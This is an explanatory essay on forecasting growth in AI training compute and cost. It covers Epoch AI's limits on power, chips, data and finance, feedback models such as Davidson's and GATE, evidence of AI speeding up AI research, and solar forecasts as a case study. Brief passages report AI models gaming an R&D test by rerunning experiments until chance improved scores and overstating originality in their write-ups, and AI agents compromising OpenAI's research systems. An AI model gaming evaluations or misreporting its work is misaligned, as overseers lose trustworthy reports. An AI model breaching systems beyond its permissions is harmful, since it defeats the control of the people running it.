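Carey, like Lohn and Musser, mostly asked who could pay. In 2024, Epoch AI examined what would be technically possible by estimating the largest training run that power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. The last column of the table gives a straight-line projection that starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and grows 5× a year.

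| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | When the projection gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Late 2030 to early 2033 |

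The limits are for 2030 and are lower in earlier years, so where the table gives a date before 2030, the projection would probably reach the limit even sooner. Considering all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach almost exactly that size in 2030 if it grew 4× a year, the rate Epoch AI measured at the time, and in spring 2029 if it grew 5× a year from Grok 4.

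"Feasible" here means that the power, chips and data could exist. Epoch AI estimated that the necessary computing cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would pay for it. The result means that physical limits don't rule out the straight line before 2030, but it doesn't give a probability that growth will follow that line.

### Money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits.

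A leading developer's computing power can grow faster than total spending for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the world's chips. Once it can no longer increase its share, Epoch AI calculates that growing its computing power 4× a year would require total spending to more than double every year. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

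Developers don't need the money themselves if others will lend it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

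Much of this lending depends on guarantees from suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Of that debt, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't cover pays 8.5%. The rates differ partly because the lenders Broadcom covers are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for a programme of this size, but the conclusion is less well supported for one ten times larger. Broadcom and two investment firms hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of such equipment through 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take up to $700 billion, and a guarantor can promise to cover only a limited amount. Lenders are also relying on revenue that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose to more than $47 billion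 by May 2026, but the amount available to borrow could fall quickly if such growth stopped.

The money that lenders can supply should be compared with the price of the whole cluster rather than the training cost, because somebody has to buy the cluster before the run starts. GPT-4's hardware cost twenty times as much as its training run. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, its $500 million run would have needed $10 billion of hardware. At 3.5× growth a year, the hardware cost would reach $1 trillion in early 2029, and the training cost would reach it in the middle of 2031.

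### Chips

Manufacturers find two steps in making most AI chips hard to expand: connecting the processor to stacks of very fast memory in a single package, and making enough of that memory. In 2024, Epoch AI used company plans for both steps to project that the number of AI chips produced would grow 30% to 100% a year until 2030. Because chips also get faster, it counted them in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that would deliver the same computing speed.

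A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. At that rate the world would have 100 million in spring 2027, or by autumn 2027 if growth slowed to 2.5× a year. The chip supply for a run of this size could therefore exist well before 2030, though developers would also want the same chips for other work.

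### Power

An H100 chip uses 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the other hardware and the cooling. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of them, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, that simpler number formats would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

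To check whether a developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI started from the total capacity of US data centres, which might grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one run. The range around this estimate was 2 to 45 GW.

Electricity costs less than chips. Epoch AI estimated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, even if developers paid for all the new power plants. The bigger problem is getting the power in time. Developers can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a long transmission line takes about ten years.

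The estimate of 30 GW now looks low. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Together they would have at least a third of the capacity Epoch AI had expected for all American AI data centres in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because each watt now runs more computation.

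### Data

A language model learns from text that developers split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI assumed that developers use 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. With D tokens, then, the number of parameters is D ÷ 20, and training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

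Training compute grows with the square of the data, so ten times as much data supports a run with a hundred times the compute. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, enough for a run of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run grows 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in autumn 2028.

Images and video could roughly double the supply of training data, and developers can train on the same data more than once. Allowing for this, Epoch AI estimated that there are 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens. The high estimate is fifty times the low one and would support more than a thousand times as much compute, the widest range for any limit Epoch AI studied.

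AI models can also generate training data. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that generating enough data might take about as much compute as the training run itself, so the total would only double. If the method works widely, the supply of data will no longer limit growth, though generating it will take extra compute. Epoch AI left generated data out of its range because the evidence was still mixed.

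### The length of a run

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. This growth can't continue for long, because a developer who starts a two-year run today would finish with old chips and old methods, and a rival who started a year later could overtake that developer. Epoch AI puts the longest useful run at around nine months and expects training times to reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

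Longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to the 5× annual growth in compute. When runs stop getting longer, growth can come only from more or faster chips, which leaves about 3.6× a year. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives nearly the same rate based on hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. The newer system would be about 160 times as powerful, which is growth of 3.55× a year. Over three years, compute would grow 47-fold at 3.6× a year, compared with 125-fold at 5×. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster, but they would then reach the limits on money and power sooner.

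A fixed run length also sets a hard limit on compute. Each training step has to finish before the next can start, and signals take time to travel between chips, so only a limited number of steps fit into nine months. This is the limit from communication delays in the table above, and it is distant. Even data centres spread across the whole United States, with 110 milliseconds of delay at each step, could complete 240 million steps in 300 days, which Epoch AI calculated would be enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

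### Construction time

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* starts from the observation that bigger projects take longer to build. The lead time, from starting a project to releasing the product, lengthens with every tenfold increase in compute. Investors who are unsure of their returns also prefer to fund one cluster and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so a longer lead time delays each later decision.

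A hypothetical example shows how much lead times could slow growth. Suppose the size of the projects developers start grows 5× a year, and every tenfold increase in size adds a year of lead time. A project ten times larger then starts 1.4 years later but finishes 2.4 years later, so finished compute grows only 2.6× a year. If each tenfold increase adds half a year instead, finished compute grows 3.3× a year. Growth slows in both cases even though nobody has run out of money, chips or power, so lead times don't give an end date the way a ceiling does.

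### A run cannot use more than all the chips

A training run's compute depends on how long it lasts and what share of the world's AI computing capacity it uses. If the largest run's compute grows 5× a year, world capacity grows 3.3× and run length stays fixed, the run's share grows about 1.5× a year (5 ÷ 3.3). The share can't pass 100%, and in practice it would stop growing well below that, because several developers compete for chips and each also needs them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run could get about 26% of the world's AI chips, with a range from 16% to 40%.

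Capacity may grow more slowly than 3.3× a year. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in total capacity will eventually fall to the same rate, and the run's share of that total would then double each year. Total growth may already be close to that rate, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists growth of 2.6× in a year.

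The table shows the years in which the share would reach 26% and 100%, counting from the start of 2026. The starting shares are illustrative.

| Starting share | 26%, capacity growing 3.3× | 100%, capacity growing 3.3× | 26%, capacity growing 2.5× | 100%, capacity growing 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2033 | 2037 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2% | 2032 | 2035 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 5% | 2029 | 2033 | 2028 | 2030 |
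| 10% | 2028 | 2031 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 20% | 2026 | 2029 | 2026 | 2028 |

The true share is probably near the top of the table. If Grok 4's training run took 100 days and its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, it would have used the equivalent of about 145,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the chips sold by mid-2025. Starting from a share of 1% to 2%, training compute could keep growing 5× a year into the early 2030s if capacity grows 3.3× a year, but only until about 2030 if capacity grows 2.5× a year.

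So far, longer training runs have made up most of the difference between growth in capacity and growth in training compute. Capacity grows 3.3× a year and run length 1.4×, so the share of capacity that a single run uses has to grow only 8% a year to keep compute on its 5× trend. Once run length reaches its limit, perhaps in 2027, that share will have to grow 1.5× a year to keep compute on the same trend.

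The supply of chips will limit the total computing power of AI companies before it limits any single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fast enough to raise their share of the world's total by a third each year, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than the world's.

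AI developers use many of the same chips to train new models and to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run existing models grows about 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens users request grows about 10×. The demand figure comes from rough proxies such as Google's total traffic, and smaller, more efficient models could meet part of the demand with fewer chips. If demand does keep growing faster than supply, a developer will have to turn away paying customers to give its next training run a larger share of its chips.

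## How forecasts model growth that changes its own rate

Growth can change speed long before it reaches a ceiling. High costs make developers hesitate while they still have money, and a successful model can pay for a larger one. Researchers call such effects feedback, because growth alters its own later rate. To model them, they start from the equation behind a straight-line projection:

dX/dt = r × X

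X is training cost or training compute, dX/dt is how fast it rises, and r is the logarithmic growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. For growth of 3.5× a year, r is ln 3.5, or 1.25. If r stays fixed, the equation gives the same result as multiplying by 3.5 every year. If r changes from year to year, total growth depends on the sum of the yearly rates:

X after T years = X₀ × e^(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

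The table shows how training cost grows from $1 billion in three scenarios. Cost grows 3.5× in the first year in all three. After that, r falls by 20% a year, stays constant, or rises by 10% a year.

| Years from start | r shrinks 20% a year | r stays constant | r rises 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $9.5 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion |
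| 3 | $21 billion | $43 billion | $63 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $150 billion | $335 billion |
| 5 | $67 billion | $525 billion | $2.1 trillion |

After two years, the highest cost is only 1.5 times the lowest. Estimates of a single model's cost can be off by more than that, so two years of data could hardly show which path developers were on. After five years, the highest cost is 31 times the lowest. On the slowing path, the yearly rates add up to at most five times the first one, so the cost never passes $525 billion, the amount that constant growth reaches in five years.

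In these examples r depends only on time. A forecaster can instead make it depend on cost, for example with r = r₀ × (1 − X ÷ K), where r₀ is the original growth rate, X is the cost of a run, and K is the most anyone will pay. If K is $1 trillion, cost still grows at 99% of the original rate when a run costs $10 billion, and at 50% of it when a run costs $500 billion. The slowdown is too small to notice until cost gets close to K, so a researcher can't find K by studying past growth.

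The rate can also rise with X, for instance if more capable AI helps developers build the next model. If r starts at 1.25 and rises by 10% with every tenfold increase in X, the equation gives an infinite value for X after about 19 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so a model with accelerating feedback needs limits too.

### Scharre's taper

Scharre expected cost growth to slow as training runs approached what private companies can afford. In the tapered projection, the doubling time starts at 9.7 months and lengthens by 1.5 months each year. Cost reaches $1 billion in 2027, when it is doubling every 17 months, and $10 billion in 2033, when it is doubling every 26 months. The largest run in 2030 costs $4.3 billion, compared with $50 billion in the straight-line projection.

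Compute falls behind the straight line by much less than cost does. Developers reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2028 on the straight line and in 2030 with the taper. By then the tapered cost is 86 times GPT-4's, and a dollar buys 14 times as many operations, which gives about 1,200 times the compute. The delay would be longer if chips stopped improving. Scharre also ran a version in which price-performance slows from 2027 and stops improving by 2035. In that version, the largest run in 2036 uses 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, compared with 17 million times on the straight line.

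Scharre calls the 1.5-month figure arbitrary and says the tapered projection "is not presented as a prediction" either. Halving the figure gives a cost of about $10 billion in 2030, and doubling it gives $1.6 billion. A taper is more plausible than endless growth at a constant rate, but it's still a conditional projection. To turn it into a forecast, somebody would have to say how likely each rate of slowing is.

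Scharre kept one growth rate fixed in every version by assuming that algorithmic efficiency, the amount of useful training developers get from each operation, doubles every 8.4 months regardless of what happens to compute. Scharre warned that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. If compute became scarce, researchers might put more effort into algorithms, but they might also progress more slowly because they learn what works by running experiments on large amounts of hardware.

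### Revenue that pays for larger runs

Scharre's projections leave out the revenue that AI companies could use to pay for larger training runs. If a developer's runs start at a tenth of its budget and their cost grows 3.5× a year, a single run will take up the whole budget after 1.8 years if the budget is fixed, but after 15 years if revenue triples the budget every year. When a model disappoints customers, it brings in less revenue and leaves less money for the next one.

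Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd doubts that such growth can last, because there isn't enough compute to serve that many customers and Anthropic can raise its prices only so far. Once chip supply is the limit, more revenue can't speed up training much, except by helping one developer outbid another or paying for new chip factories, which take years to build.

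### Davidson's model and GATE

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, combined the effects of money and AI-assisted research in one model. He assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it.

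The model's inputs include world output, spending on training, and research on chips and algorithms. The model uses these to calculate how much effective compute developers have and how much cognitive work AI can do with it. Automated work adds to research, which improves chips and algorithms, and to economic output, which pays for larger training runs. The next step of the calculation therefore starts from higher values. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the online version, where users can enter their own assumptions.

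According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's main result is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

That duration depends most on what Davidson calls the FLOP gap, according to a reviewer's answers in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap is the factor by which training compute has to grow between the start and end of takeoff. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, effective compute grows about 13× a year. Without feedback, it would cross a gap of 100 in 1.8 years, 10,000 in 3.5 years and a million in 5.3 years. If feedback doubled the logarithmic growth rate, each of those times would halve. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so researchers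 can estimate the gap only from indirect evidence.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a fuller account of the economy. A user doesn't enter a growth rate for AI spending, because the model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. It has three parts:

- Investment in chips, factories and research produces effective compute.
- Effective compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and more of each kind.
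- The extra work raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

*GATE* also includes constraints that slow this loop. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra, and energy limits and tasks that AI can't yet do can hold back growth. The model calculates how investment, automation, output and consumption change over time under the user's assumptions.

In *GATE*, an imaginary social planner sets investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows how much automation each increase in compute will bring. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of the research they pay for. Two optional settings account for these problems, and Epoch AI expects both to reduce investment. But companies trying to stay ahead of rivals could invest more than the planner would.

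The model also leaves out the supply of training data, assumes a fixed set of work tasks and treats algorithmic progress as a single number. *GATE* is therefore better for comparing assumptions than for predicting what companies will spend in a given year.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In *GATE*, growth accelerates because AI raises economic output and part of that output pays for more AI. Davidson's model adds a second loop, in which AI does some of the research that produces better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were already working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. This measures activity rather than progress. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed human intervention at least once in over half of cases, and they did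 very little high-level planning.

An agent that could run a whole research project would be a much bigger step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this ability by giving two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asking them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen that method.

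OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real gain. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it fully, so the models had trouble carrying out the research as well as coming up with the idea. The test covers only one research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

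METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic as a whole, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

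The estimate is uncertain. The new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

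These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up a human team without being able to replace it. If agents do 80% of a team's work at ten times human speed and people do the rest at the old speed, the team works 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would work only five times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects that as agents take over more work, the tasks they can't do will increasingly hold back progress.

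Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, so that each better model speeds up work on the next, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. This projection is also conditional, but its growth rate rises. If the true pace were 1.1 times the old one, there would be little acceleration to compound.

Faster research raises effective compute before it affects training compute or training cost, and better algorithms could even make training cheaper. Cost is more likely to rise if better models bring in more revenue or investment for larger runs. If models start improving twice as fast, a forecaster shouldn't assume that training cost will also grow twice as fast.

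### Whether scarce compute would block the loop

Researchers disagree about what would happen if AI supplied almost unlimited research labour but the number of chips stayed the same. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill ask how much progress would speed up with a million AIs that each surpassed the best human researchers, and argue that existing answers rest on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

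The disagreement is about whether labour can replace experiments. A standard formula in economics combines the two like this:

research input = E^(1−α) × L^α

Research input can be modelled as L^α × E^(1−α), where L is research labour, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. If α is two thirds, a million times as much labour raises research input 10,000-fold with no extra chips. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are busy. It is hard to tell which assumption is right using data from years when labour and compute grew together.

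In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how AI would progress if experimental compute is the bottleneck. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

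In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, and ideas may get harder to find. This gives two relationships between growth rates:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

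The parameter λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and γ measures how much the time horizon increases with effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

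Halving compute growth has a much smaller effect if, as Scharre assumes, algorithms progress independently of compute. Whitfill and colleagues take an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ ÷ β from earlier work. At that value, algorithms contribute almost as much to growth as training compute does. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only 26%, compared with 50% when algorithmic progress is linked to compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human labour contributes to research, with α at 0.67. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

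One slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported. It assumes that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that and that chips keep improving at their past pace. In this scenario, compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

AI then reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 on the old trend would arrive one year late, and one due in 2034 would arrive six years late.

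To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The versions within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest versions. When the researchers allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. The test covers only two families of AI models, and the researchers don't consider it decisive.

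The size of these delays depends heavily on the assumption that research labour isn't a bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI researchers. METR's later findings at Anthropic count against it, because models there improved faster without a matching rise in compute growth. But METR's result covers a short period at one company, and compute could still become the main bottleneck as AI takes over more of the labour. The delays are best read as estimates of what a compute slowdown would cause if AI did little to speed up research.

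### When a projection changes what people do

A published projection can create feedback, because investors, suppliers and governments act on it. Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers later planned around the trend with shared roadmaps, which helped the projection come true. An equipment maker, for example, could start developing a machine years ahead, expecting the rest of the industry to be ready for it when it was finished.

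A projection of AI compute could have the same effect if memory makers, power companies and lenders all planned for it. An optional setting in *GATE* lets investors start with beliefs about how much automation a given amount of compute will bring and revise them as results come in. Investment then rises after good results and falls after bad ones. The model doesn't include published forecasts, but in reality they could influence the same beliefs.

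A projection can also cause its own failure by alarming people enough that they stop the growth. Suppose lawmakers will cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP if they expect any to exceed 10²⁸, and developers will reach 10²⁹ if there is no cap. If lawmakers believe a forecast of 10²⁹, it will be wrong because they will impose the cap. A forecast of 10²⁷ would also be wrong if they believed it, because they would leave training runs uncapped. The conditional claim "without a cap, training runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP" is correct in both cases, although nobody can check it directly once the cap exists.

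How much a rule slows growth depends on what it covers. In July 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, and total use hardly changed. OpenAI was responding to safety problems rather than to a projection, but a law that restricted only one kind of model could also leave total compute use almost unchanged.

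### Parameters that nobody can measure well

Critics of feedback models object that each loop adds parameters that researchers can't measure well. Besides a starting value and a growth rate, Davidson's model needs the FLOP gap, and Whitfill and colleagues' model needs a measure of how strongly experiments improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5× a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×. A modeller with several such parameters can produce almost any result by choosing values that each look reasonable.

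Even defining what to forecast is difficult. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in effective compute growth before 2029. METR worked with other experts to define this acceleration carefully, but some participants still seemed to interpret it differently. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

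Modellers can reply that leaving out a parameter is also an assumption. A straight-line projection sets to zero the effects of AI on its own development and of rising costs on investment. Feedback models give these effects explicit values, which users of Davidson's model or *GATE* can change to see which ones matter. That is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make their central estimates accurate. We can only learn whether they predict better than a simple trend by comparing their forecasts with what happens.

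Researchers are trying to reduce the problem with simpler models and better data. Thomas Kwa of METR described a model of AI research automation with only eight parameters. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty research tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. These ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, but repeating them over several years and comparing them with measured speedups could replace some of the guesses about how strongly AI accelerates its own development.

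## When extending a trend is a good forecast

A forecaster who distrusts feedback models has a serious argument for simply extending the line and calling the result a forecast. A long trend already reflects everything that has sped growth up or held it back, including causes nobody has identified. An expert who predicts a slowdown has to be right about a particular obstacle and when it will matter. In several fields, simple extrapolation has beaten detailed models, and growth has passed limits that experts expected to stop it.

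In 2018, OpenAI gave several reasons why growth in training compute might continue. New companies were designing AI chips, and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. The hardware for the largest training runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a "mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This claim is weaker than a prediction that growth will continue, and OpenAI added that past trends can't show how long growth will last.

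Epoch AI expects the trends in compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. The record of similar forecasts could support this forecast, as could evidence that the causes of growth will last four more years.

### The solar record

People who trust trend lines often point to solar power. In 2010 the International Energy Agency published an outlook that implied about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2017. The world had about 400 gigawatts by then, according to the broadcaster DW. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency kept underestimating solar growth. Each new outlook started from the latest installation figures and then held annual installations roughly flat.

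The IEA's shorter-range forecasts for all renewables followed the same pattern. After a record 153 GW of new capacity in 2015, the agency expected 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*. Additions instead set a new record every year and reached 800 GW in 2025, as the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace's projections were also too low, so dislike of solar power can't fully explain such misses.

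Forecasts of solar costs did no better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many of the models also set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. A forecast made in 2010 by extending the past relationship between cost and production came far closer.

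The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that this answer excuses any error. The defence works for a single scenario whose conditions never came about, but less well when actual outcomes fall outside a whole set of scenarios. Way and colleagues found that projected costs were higher than actual costs even in the scenarios that assumed the strongest climate policy and the fastest innovation.

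Extending the line would also have failed, but in the other direction. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) noted that solar energy had grown 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied 0.22% of the world's energy. If that growth continued while total energy use grew 2.6% a year, solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. They offered this as a simple extrapolation, mainly to put more pessimistic claims in perspective.

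Farmer and Lafond's line implied that solar would supply roughly a tenth of the world's energy by 2025. Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity that year, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity production accounts for about 40% of energy use, so solar's share of all energy was 3% to 4%, around a third of what the line implied. The IEA scenario they criticised also missed badly, but in the other direction. It had solar at 16% of electricity in 2050, and solar had already reached half that share by 2025.

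Solar growth has since slowed sharply. The industry group SolarPower Europe found that annual installations grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. Extending the 2024 rate for two years would have given more than 1,000 GW of new capacity in 2026, but SolarPower Europe now expects 612 GW.

The IEA expects even less, 547 GW after 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first fall in over a decade. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, explains that the main cause is a rule change in China, which now makes solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. In August 2026 the research company BloombergNEF still expected 649 GW, but by November it had cut that to 556 GW. The IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. It has forecast a nearly flat line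 before, but this time it may be right, because something that drove the growth has changed.

### From a trend to a probability distribution

Measuring how often trends continue requires many cases. Farmer and Lafond used cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to chemicals and beer. They forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible past starting date, using only the previous six years of data each time. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

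Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. With an ordinary fitted line, the forecast would return to the line because deviations from it are assumed to be temporary.

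The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and adds it once for each year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is:

K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

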